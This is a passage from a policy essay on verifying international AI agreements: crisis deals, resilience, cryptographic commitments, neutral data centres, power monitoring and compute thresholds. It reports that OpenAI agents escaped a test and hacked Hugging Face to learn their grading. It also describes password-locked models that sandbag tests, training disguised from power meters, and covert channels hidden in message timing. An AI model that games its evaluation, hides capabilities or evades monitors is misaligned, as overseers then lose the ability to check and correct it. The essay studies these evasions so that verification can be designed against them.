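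Some of the people most worried about abuse also want similar tools. Forethought wants AI companies to disclose how they use their compute and auditors to search models for secret loyalties. Barez and colleagues propose audit logs whose accuracy outsiders could check cryptographically, so that journalists and campaigners could tell whether an agency was obeying privacy rules. Robert Trager, whose case for verification between competitors came up earlier, co-wrote the paper. These proposals let the public and its representatives check on powerful institutions, which a chip registry open only to an intelligence agency would not do, even if it used much of the same technology.

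A treaty might also need less power behind it than critics fear. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, so somebody has to punish cheats. Carlsmith thinks a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may be closer to a *stag hunt*, in which each player would rather cooperate if the other will. He imagines a country that believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

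If extinction counts as 0 and a world led by one's own country counts as 1, rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. If both wait, the result is worth 0.9 times the value of a world in which neither side dominates, so waiting is better whenever that value is above about 0.56. If two countries both saw things this way, each would mainly need to know what the other was doing. They could learn this through verification, without a world body able to shut down data centres. But Carlsmith points out that a leader who does not believe in the danger might rush anyway, and the other country would then want a way to stop him.

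### What a crisis would leave time for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Some people who study how a slowdown might happen expect governments to arrange it in a panic, using whatever tools they have at the time, so the first agreement on advanced AI may look nothing like a treaty with a permanent inspectorate.

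They compare two episodes from the nuclear age. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to put into effect. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days, and President Kennedy worked through it with about fifteen advisers who had incomplete information. A US president who suddenly came to fear superintelligence would be in a position more like Kennedy's. On this view, two to four weeks of confusion would produce a rough interim deal, which would give governments about three months to develop better tools and negotiate a more lasting agreement.

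Governments would rely mostly on spies, satellites, inspectors and export data to check compliance with the interim deal, because in a crisis they will not rely on technology that their security agencies have never used. These methods might be enough for a short time. Only a few data centres can run the largest training jobs, so inspectors would have few places to watch, and frightened governments might accept intrusive visits that they would normally refuse.

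If this forecast is right, much of today's verification research is misdirected. Fewer than 100 people now work seriously on monitoring and verifying advanced AI. After a crisis deal, that number might grow by a factor of 100 or 1,000, the number of senior staff might grow even faster, and much more money would be available. The US government provided about $4.6 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a tiny fraction of that would exceed everything ever spent on AI verification. A workforce of 10,000 could put in as many hours in about a week as 100 people do in two years. Work on elaborate chip-based controls, cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, and full systems for mutual inspection could therefore wait.

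The people who make this argument still want substantial preparation now, including tools simple enough to use in the first weeks. Their list includes systems by which computers can prove what they are running, records that track chips through the supply chain, thermal and satellite monitoring, and tested procedures for inspectors. They also want someone to work out in advance what existing intelligence methods can and cannot detect, and to have a briefing ready for the president. Philanthropists could offer prizes for tools close to deployment. Basic compute accounting is therefore among the first things they would build. Agent identity hardly matters to this sort of deal, which concerns what data centres may do.

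Others who share this outlook think that human auditors may be enough for a first slowdown. An inspector could walk through a data centre and check that it lacks the fast networking equipment needed to join thousands of chips into one large training run. The check would give a clear result and reveal almost nothing about the owner's models. A country could still use its chips for smaller experiments and slowly improve its algorithms, so a ban on the equipment would weaken over time. Supporters accept this because even an imperfect ban would allow time to develop better technology. There is less agreement about how much anyone can usefully prepare. One view is that a few weeks of work would cover most of it, and another is that the main obstacle is persuading someone in power to act at all.

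Supporters of early building can accept much of this, and IFP already assumes that intelligence agencies might have to fill in at first. But if governments in a crisis will trust only systems they already know, someone has to install those systems beforehand and let security agencies try to break them, which is an argument for starting sooner. Jasjeet Sekhon, a supporter of the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in a comment published with it that people can manage the risks only if they build tools for pacing before they need them. In another comment, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. A bad implementation seems more likely if engineers have to finish the work in three months.

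The calculation about staff also assumes that extra people can speed up every part of the job. They can write and test software faster, but they may not be able to do much about the time it takes to design a new chip, manufacture it and put it in data centres, or the time two hostile governments need to satisfy themselves that it has no back door. Harack expects a robust verification system to take a few years. If it took even one year from the start of the crisis, a three-month deal would run out nine months before the system was ready. Governments might extend the deal, and the people who expect a crisis guess that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point at which the United States had stopped. That leaves room for one or two extensions before an American president began to worry about the lead, but not for a research programme lasting several years.

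Both sides of the dispute about timing want inspection procedures and a record of where the chips are. They disagree about whether to start developing technology that takes years to build and has no use before a treaty. The answer depends mostly on how long an improvised agreement would hold.

### Preparing to absorb the harm

Even a rough crisis deal assumes that governments can keep the most dangerous AI in a few hands for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Much like the RAND researchers who study deep uncertainty, they think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore want policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove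 wrong.

The policy they choose is *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm and go on working. It means acting before the harm occurs, so that less damage follows when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor regard three groups of measures as "no regret" policies:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building up expertise in government, funding research on risks, requiring transparency from developers and increasing international cooperation
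- setting up early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and defences against particular dangers

A fourth group, which includes the open release of AI models, would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The recommendation is to take cautious steps in that direction and be ready to change course.

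Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Governments that persisted would need increasingly harsh restrictions. Such a policy is also brittle, because if someone leaks a model or an adversary learns to train its own, the main defence is gone, and a society that relied on it may have neglected the others. Nonproliferation also gives the few remaining suppliers more power, and a flaw in one of their models affects everyone who uses it. They compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

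*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The paper finds no equivalent for AI, and estimates that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. If restrictions delay the spread of capabilities by only those few months, it argues, the urgent task is to strengthen defences in that time. Whether or not attackers use AI, hospitals, schools and power grids need help finding weaknesses in their computers, and companies that make synthetic DNA need to screen their orders.

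The essay also describes how the US government tried to limit encryption by imposing export controls, proposing back doors and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept some modest controls. They think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that reasonable people can disagree about export controls on chips.

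Others share parts of this outlook. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of national AI strategy. FAS and FLI's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) traces the risks of AI to interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, whereas arms control and export rules developed around particular technologies and actors. If the framework is right about where the risks come from, tools modelled on arms inspection may miss many of them.

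Events in 2026 changed some of Narayanan and Kapoor's views. Hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies run themselves as a main way to pace AI development. But they still hold their central claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence.

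Much of this criticism concerns restrictions on who may have AI, but a government could use these tools without imposing any. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency and international cooperation among the policies they would not regret, and verification could serve both. Agent identity would make liability for agents easier to enforce. Compute accounting is harder to defend in this way. A government could use a chip registry only to learn who has large clusters, but it would also need one to enforce a licensing scheme, so people who oppose licensing have reason to distrust a registry.

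Supporters also reply that society cannot absorb every kind of harm, and that resilience would do little about a permanent loss of human control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably have to be international, and each side would then want assurance that the other was complying.

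Narayanan and Kapoor call that danger speculative, meaning that research may yet show the true risk to be zero. They expect a system that misunderstood its orders to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and they treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. People who find this persuasive will probably see little need for an international slowdown, but others will want the means to verify one, even if they also support everything on the resilience list.

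Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate, and that the US government is not good at this. A few verification prototypes would cost far less than securing every hospital and power grid, so governments could fund them without cutting spending on resilience. The two approaches conflict more when governments go beyond research and restrict access to the best models, because this also limits which defenders can use them.

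### Five questions in dispute

The disagreements come down to five questions, and the evidence on each is of a different kind.

1. Can rivals verify an agreement without exposing their secrets? If they can, Carlsmith's route from a treaty to a single shared project becomes much less likely. If they cannot, the country in the lead has a strong reason to refuse inspection.
2. Does counting compute still show who has powerful AI? Plans for a crisis deal depend on the largest training runs needing a few conspicuous data centres, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect falling costs to make those data centres matter less.
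3. Can investigators trace an action to an AI agent, and to someone answerable for it? Liability is worth little if they cannot, and a system that traces honest users while criminals escape would have the costs of surveillance with few of the benefits.
4. Do the tools make one dominant power more likely, or more dangerous? Even a small effect on the odds could outweigh the benefits if the power in question would be a tyranny.
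5. Do the tools hold up against threats and long-run selection? A system might work well on the day an agreement begins, then fail when a state threatens the inspectors, or when the agents best at avoiding identification have multiplied.

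## Can rivals verify an agreement without exposing their secrets?

Evidence that a state is keeping an agreement may also show its rivals how to attack it or copy its technology. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough monitoring to reassure the other side but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and foreign powers would use that information to attack his regime.

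Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to AI in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They expect the trade-off to be worst when the information is sensitive, when the other side's spies don't already know it, and when inspectors see a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because useful inspections would expose biotechnology companies' trade secrets. An AI inspection could expose a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), the code used to train it, and whatever an army or intelligence agency was doing with it.

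AI agreements also tend to require proof that something did not happen. A state can show that it ran a permitted program by producing the program, but to show that it ran nothing forbidden, it has to account for everything its chips did, including secret work that broke no rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that proving what all or nearly all of a data centre's significant work was leaves no room for a significant violation. It is difficult to give that full account without letting the other side read it.

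### Commitments and a neutral data centre

The scheme that Harack and colleagues propose relies on *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment is a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. In a simple version, the state that is proving its compliance (the prover) takes a record *x*, adds a long random number *r*, and computes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *x*),

where *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. The prover gives *c* to the state that is checking (the verifier) and keeps *x* and *r*. Because of the random number, the verifier cannot guess likely records and compare their hashes with *c*. And if the prover later produces an altered record, its hash will not match.

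The scheme then works as follows:

1. Both states inspect the prover's data centre and agree on what hardware it contains. They install sensors that would reveal tampering but cannot read the computations, and they close every route for data except the ones they monitor.
2. As the chips work, hardware that both sides have approved issues commitments to the code, the inputs and the outputs. Security features inside the chips can do this, and so can special devices on the network. The verifier receives the commitments, while the prover stores the full records.
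3. Later, the prover sends the records in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both states have inspected and which might stand in a third country. The verifier sends its tests there, also encrypted.
4. Computers in the neutral data centre hash the records and compare the results with the earlier commitments. If they match, the computers run the tests.
5. Both states receive the results, and the neutral data centre deletes the records.

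The verifier never holds the records. If it receives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, it learns at most 1,000 bits, whereas a one-gigabyte model file contains eight billion.

Suppose an agreement allows a cluster of chips to run an approved model for customers but not to train models. Training changes a model's weights, which stay fixed when the model is only being run (inference). The prover commits to the approved weights at the start of the month. For each customer request, it then commits to the request, the answer and the identity of the model. At the end of the month, the verifier picks records at random, and the neutral data centre reruns the approved model on those requests to check whether the answers match.

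The prover committed to its records before it knew which ones the verifier would check, so it could not correct only those. If a fraction *f* of the records are false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance that it misses every false one is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 leaves a 5% chance of missing them all. If 0.1% are false, the verifier must check about 3,000 to reach the same 5%.

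However, sampling cannot find work that left no record. The prover could answer every customer honestly and train a secret model on the spare chips. The verifier therefore needs the records to account for everything the cluster did. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier reruns the declared work and estimates that it took 430,000, it has to find out what the chips were doing for the other 290,000. A power meter can help, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

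A meter may be able to detect training directly. In synchronous training, many chips go through each step together, which produces a regular rhythm in their power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in a cluster that is supposed to be doing only inference. It caught most of the disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The result covers only synchronous training, and somebody may invent a better disguise.

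Other researchers are measuring closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses Amodo sensors to measure the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200. But Harack and colleagues warn that about a thousand power readings a second can reveal data that a chip is processing, even if the chip's own security features are switched on. Readings averaged over longer periods or many chips are much safer. Engineers therefore need a meter that is precise enough to detect training but too coarse to reveal what the model is working on.

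Network devices have a similar weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would copy, hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. The verifier could then ask the prover to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The design is schematic, and a dishonest operator could still get some secret messages through, perhaps by hiding information in the exact timing of messages or in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise.

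The scheme also has trouble with AI agents. If a model searches the internet or operates other software during a task, data can enter and leave through those tools, and Harack and colleagues say their method cannot verify such work by itself. That excludes a lot of inference now that agents are widely used. The inference-only claim is easiest to prove for a cluster whose only outside connections carry customers' requests and the model's answers.

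### Why the tests must stay secret too

In the inference example, the verifier keeps only its choice of records secret. It has more to hide when an agreement limits a model's capabilities, such as the ability to help someone design a biological weapon. The neutral data centre would then ask the model questions and score its answers. If the prover knew the questions, it could train the model to fail them and leave its other dangerous knowledge intact.

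A more careful cheat could build a model that performs badly unless the request contains a password. Testers would see a weak and compliant model, while the prover's staff would type the password and use its full capabilities. The verifier might find the trick by examining the training code and data, but it would not want to tell the prover in advance exactly what it was looking for.

Secret tests also pose a risk to the prover, because even one yes-or-no answer can be valuable if the question is "Does this training code use the following method?" A series of such questions could reveal much of what a leading laboratory knows. Harack and colleagues would therefore let the prover examine the test code before it runs and refuse any test that asks for too much. The questions put to the model could stay hidden, but both sides would be able to inspect the program that asks them and reports the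 score. If the prover kept refusing reasonable tests, the verifier would grow suspicious. The paper does not settle how the two sides would agree on tests of training code, since seeing such a test may show a cheating prover what to avoid.

As a last resort, human assessors could enter the neutral data centre and look at the disputed material. The prover could not wipe their memories afterwards, as it could wipe a computer's. The paper suggests letting an assessor send out only one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from outside the building. In the most sensitive cases, assessors might have to live apart from most of society for years. Harack and colleagues think such isolation would usually be unworkable, but might be acceptable to save an important agreement from collapse.

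### Six ways to catch a cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It divides verification into confirming that declared work follows the rules and confirming that no undeclared work is going on. Because any one verification method might fail, it recommends building six and keeping them as separate as possible.

| Layer | How it works | Advantage | Weakness |
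|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
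| Analog sensors | Meters estimate the total computing done, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Needs separate trusted clusters and has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, confidential channel | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know about the cheating, and how loyal they are |
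| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, and arms inspectors have done it before | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | May work without the other side's consent | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Independent layers of verification are valuable because a cheat is less likely to evade all of them than any one of them. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one system and a 5% chance of beating another. If the two are independent, the chance of beating both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%.

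Multiplying the layers' miss rates understates the chance of escape if one weakness affects several layers. If six independent layers each miss half of all violations, a violation escapes all six about 1.6% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the cheat has found a way round all six at once, perhaps by bribing the people who install the equipment and threatening the staff who might report it, the overall chance of escape rises to about 11%. A seventh layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. A verifier should therefore prefer devices from different makers, checked by different teams, and keep human sources that do not depend on the devices.

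The layers also differ in what they reveal. Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but an employee may tell an inspector much more than was asked. The devices could in principle protect secrets better, because engineers can restrict what the devices record and transmit.

### How ready the parts are

For now, the human layers are the most usable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that a determined state will be able to get round the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari (2026) reaches a similar view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey that rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. Cloud providers' billing records and data centres' electricity meters already work. Tamper-resistant meters inside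 chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and chips that enforce limits by themselves still need research.

Nvidia's H100 chip already has internal counters for the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software on the machine can access them. They might be good enough for a cloud company cooperating with its own government. For a treaty, Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip controls, then another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He also warns that the work depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last.

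Devices outside the chips could arrive much sooner. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them in as little as several months of focused effort, partly because the devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing. Even so, they think nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing if an agreement took effect today, though this should be possible after five years of serious work. An agreement in the next year or two would have to rely on inspectors, intelligence and whatever devices engineers could add to existing machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also predicts that simple methods will be critical if governments need verification soon.

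Evidence about cheating is improving, though. Ansari reports that software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the computers' owner cooperates, but that no one had systematically tested it on owners who try to disguise their work. He also found no published false-alarm rate for methods based on power use. Six months later, the power-meter study described above tested its detector against deliberate disguises. The field needs many more such experiments, preferably with the attackers and defenders on different teams.

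OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried out the confidential part of the scheme in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Each side supplied a secret file and a fake version of it. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes, and both sides reviewed and signed the code. The real files then went, encrypted, to a protected area, or enclave, on an Nvidia H100 chip, which ran the test and released the result only to the researcher. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

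GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could also see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues left open whether a large model spread over many chips would leak information through the timing of messages between them.

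OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial that used real secrets. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions. They could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

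These trials make the neutral data centre more believable, since its main job is to run one party's secret test on another party's secret model. But they were much easier than verifying a treaty would be, because everyone involved wanted the test to succeed. Google also chose which model to offer, and a test of that model cannot show what else was running in Google's data centres. Checking that under a treaty would require the commitments and the accounting.

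### Hardware in a rival's hands

The enclaves in both trials are a form of confidential computing. Each chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of what code it is running. A remote party who trusts the key can trust the statement without trusting the computer's owner. This works only if the owner cannot extract the key or interfere with the chip.

That may be good enough for commercial customers, but a great power has laboratories, specialist staff and years to work on the problem, and it owns the building where the chips are. Harack and colleagues conclude that no kind of hardware control can withstand a great power with unrestricted physical access. They advise treating a system as vulnerable unless experts have attacked it for years or decades without success, though they do not claim that any particular state can break any particular chip.

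The verifier and the prover may also distrust the chip manufacturer. An American company designs the chips that both trials used, and a Chinese official might wonder whether the company had added a backdoor. Inspectors cannot find out by examining a finished chip, because it is too complex and the methods that might reveal its full structure would destroy it. They could monitor the factory, but chipmakers guard their production methods closely.

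Several measures would make cheating harder. Guards and cameras from both sides could watch the chips, so that the owner never had unrestricted access. The most trusted devices could use older, simpler chips that both sides can check or make together. The Chinese and American governments could also each build a device to monitor the same cable, and both devices would have to issue identical commitments. Ansari suggests that all such equipment should be *tamper-evident*, like the seals on nuclear equipment, so that interference leaves traces an inspector would find. He thinks requiring hardware that no state could ever break would be the wrong test.

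The neutral data centre needs the strongest protection because it would hold both sides' secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might keep the right to erase or destroy the centre's memory if someone attacked it. They say that construction could start now, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, and that much of the future of AI verification depends on whether engineers can solve them.

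### Switching off what nobody can verify

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by changing what happens when the evidence is unclear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it is safe, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China through an executive council. The agreement would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

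Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to power those chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

It is far easier to confirm that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing. Inspectors can check the power cable without learning anything about anyone's model. The rule also gives the party being inspected a reason to cooperate, because better verification would let it switch its chips back on. Under the draft, the coalition would work on tamper-resistant controls for the chips, so that owners could do more permitted work with fewer inspections.

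In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider monitored data centres the more manageable part of the problem because of this fallback. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think governments could manage the first two with today's supply chain, because in the worst case a government could shut down a monitored site or stop a chip factory. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less compute. They assessed only whether the measures would work technically, not whether any state would accept them.

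A great power might well refuse to shut down its chips. Chips that are off cannot run hospitals' software or analyse satellite images, so a rival could do real damage by claiming to doubt them. The draft would need a way to settle disputes about whether the evidence was good enough, and somebody with the authority to order a shutdown. Its limits on research are even more intrusive because inspectors would enforce them partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They accept both drawbacks because they believe the race to superintelligence is likely to end in human extinction.

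Inspectors learn little from walking through a data centre, but a glimpse of an advanced weapon nearby may reveal a lot. States could therefore make inspections easier to accept by building AI data centres well away from military sites. This costs little if they plan it before construction starts.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to check

The United States and China opened a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping issued a statement on military AI in November. A joint US-China paper followed on 24 November. All three can exist without either country checking what the other says, and each would need a different kind of verification.

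An incident channel depends on what governments choose to report. The Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl disaster secret, and a government whose AI system had escaped its control might be just as reluctant to admit it. But if data centres routinely kept records of their work that outsiders could verify, a government could prove parts of its account. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions records that could confirm whether a model had tried to cheat in its training or its safety tests. Detecting emergencies that a government does not report is harder. Harack and colleagues think states could not yet verify an agreement to detect such emergencies, and say only "maybe" for five years from now.

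Military AI is the hardest subject of the three. A government's statement of intent cannot be verified, because there is nothing to inspect. Even detailed rules would be difficult to check, since weapons move and armies keep their software and locations secret. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years of work.

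One speculative proposal for military computing would have both sides inspect and seal a small data centre built into a shipping container, which its owner could then move anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were following the rules. But a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or even a small earthquake, note exactly when the container's sensors registered it, and work out where the container was. The owner would need shielding and less precise sensors to prevent this.

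A joint paper can help prepare an agreement without obliging either government to admit inspectors. During the Cold War, American and Soviet teams developed and tested nuclear verification methods together, and new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. American and Chinese engineers could likewise develop and test a network tap or a tamper-evident seal long before their governments agreed on any limits.

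The governments could also begin with something less revealing than an inspection. Each could list the location of every large AI data centre it has and give the other a cryptographic commitment to each entry. Neither would learn the other's locations at first. As trust grew, or in response to a challenge, they could reveal entries one at a time, and each could confirm that the other had not changed them. They would still need another way to find any data centre left off the list.

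## Does counting compute still show who has powerful AI?

Checking a rival's data centres can limit its AI only if powerful AI needs a lot of computing. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less compute than the thresholds several laws use to define the most advanced AI. Counting chips can still show who the biggest developers are, but it is becoming less useful for finding a small group that wants to stay hidden.

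### How to build an account of compute

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical and scarce, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments could use compute to see who is developing AI, influence who gets the resources for it, and enforce rules.

An auditor can check chip sales records against electricity use, cloud companies' bills and developers' reports of their training runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that a research group can estimate a developer's computing capacity from mostly public information. OpenAI's data centres used an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, with about three months between sale and use. An H100 in its server needs about 1,275 watts, and other equipment adds about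 14%. Dividing the power among the chip types gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, and the price of renting chips, which gave 1.64 million.

The two methods' estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. Anthropic's capacity is even harder to estimate, because the main figure for its power use comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while reported cloud spending suggests 42%.

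Estimates like these can identify the largest developers but not a secret project. The range for OpenAI alone spans 940,000 chips, while a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that probably more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was outside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta. A government with sales records and the power to inspect would do much better.

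### A threshold that leading models no longer reach

Before a training run starts, a developer can calculate how many FLOP it will use, but nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Governments have therefore used FLOP to decide which models need extra precautions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which regulators presume a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both use 10²⁶ FLOP.

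Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. These totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals.

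Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a longer article the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's detailed Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He thinks that as research becomes more productive, a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any one training run, even if it did not limit its own pace.

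### How quickly the number of chips could fall

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score *C* for each model, and related it to the model's training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six,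 each year.

The estimate is rough because *k* is based on only 12 models. The central figure is 4, 5 or 20, depending on the Llama generation, and the full range is 1 (no gain) to 50.

To convert this into chips, suppose an H100 does 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision. It does about 3.1×10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table below shows how many chips the same capability would need later at three rates of progress. The slowest rate, which Carlsmith cites, halves the compute needed every eight months. The last column uses the 16 H100s that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep outside monitored sites.

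| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.8-fold | 32,000 | 11,000 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 7.3 |
| 6-fold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 890 | 150 | 4.2 |
| 20-fold | 32,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 4 | 2.5 |

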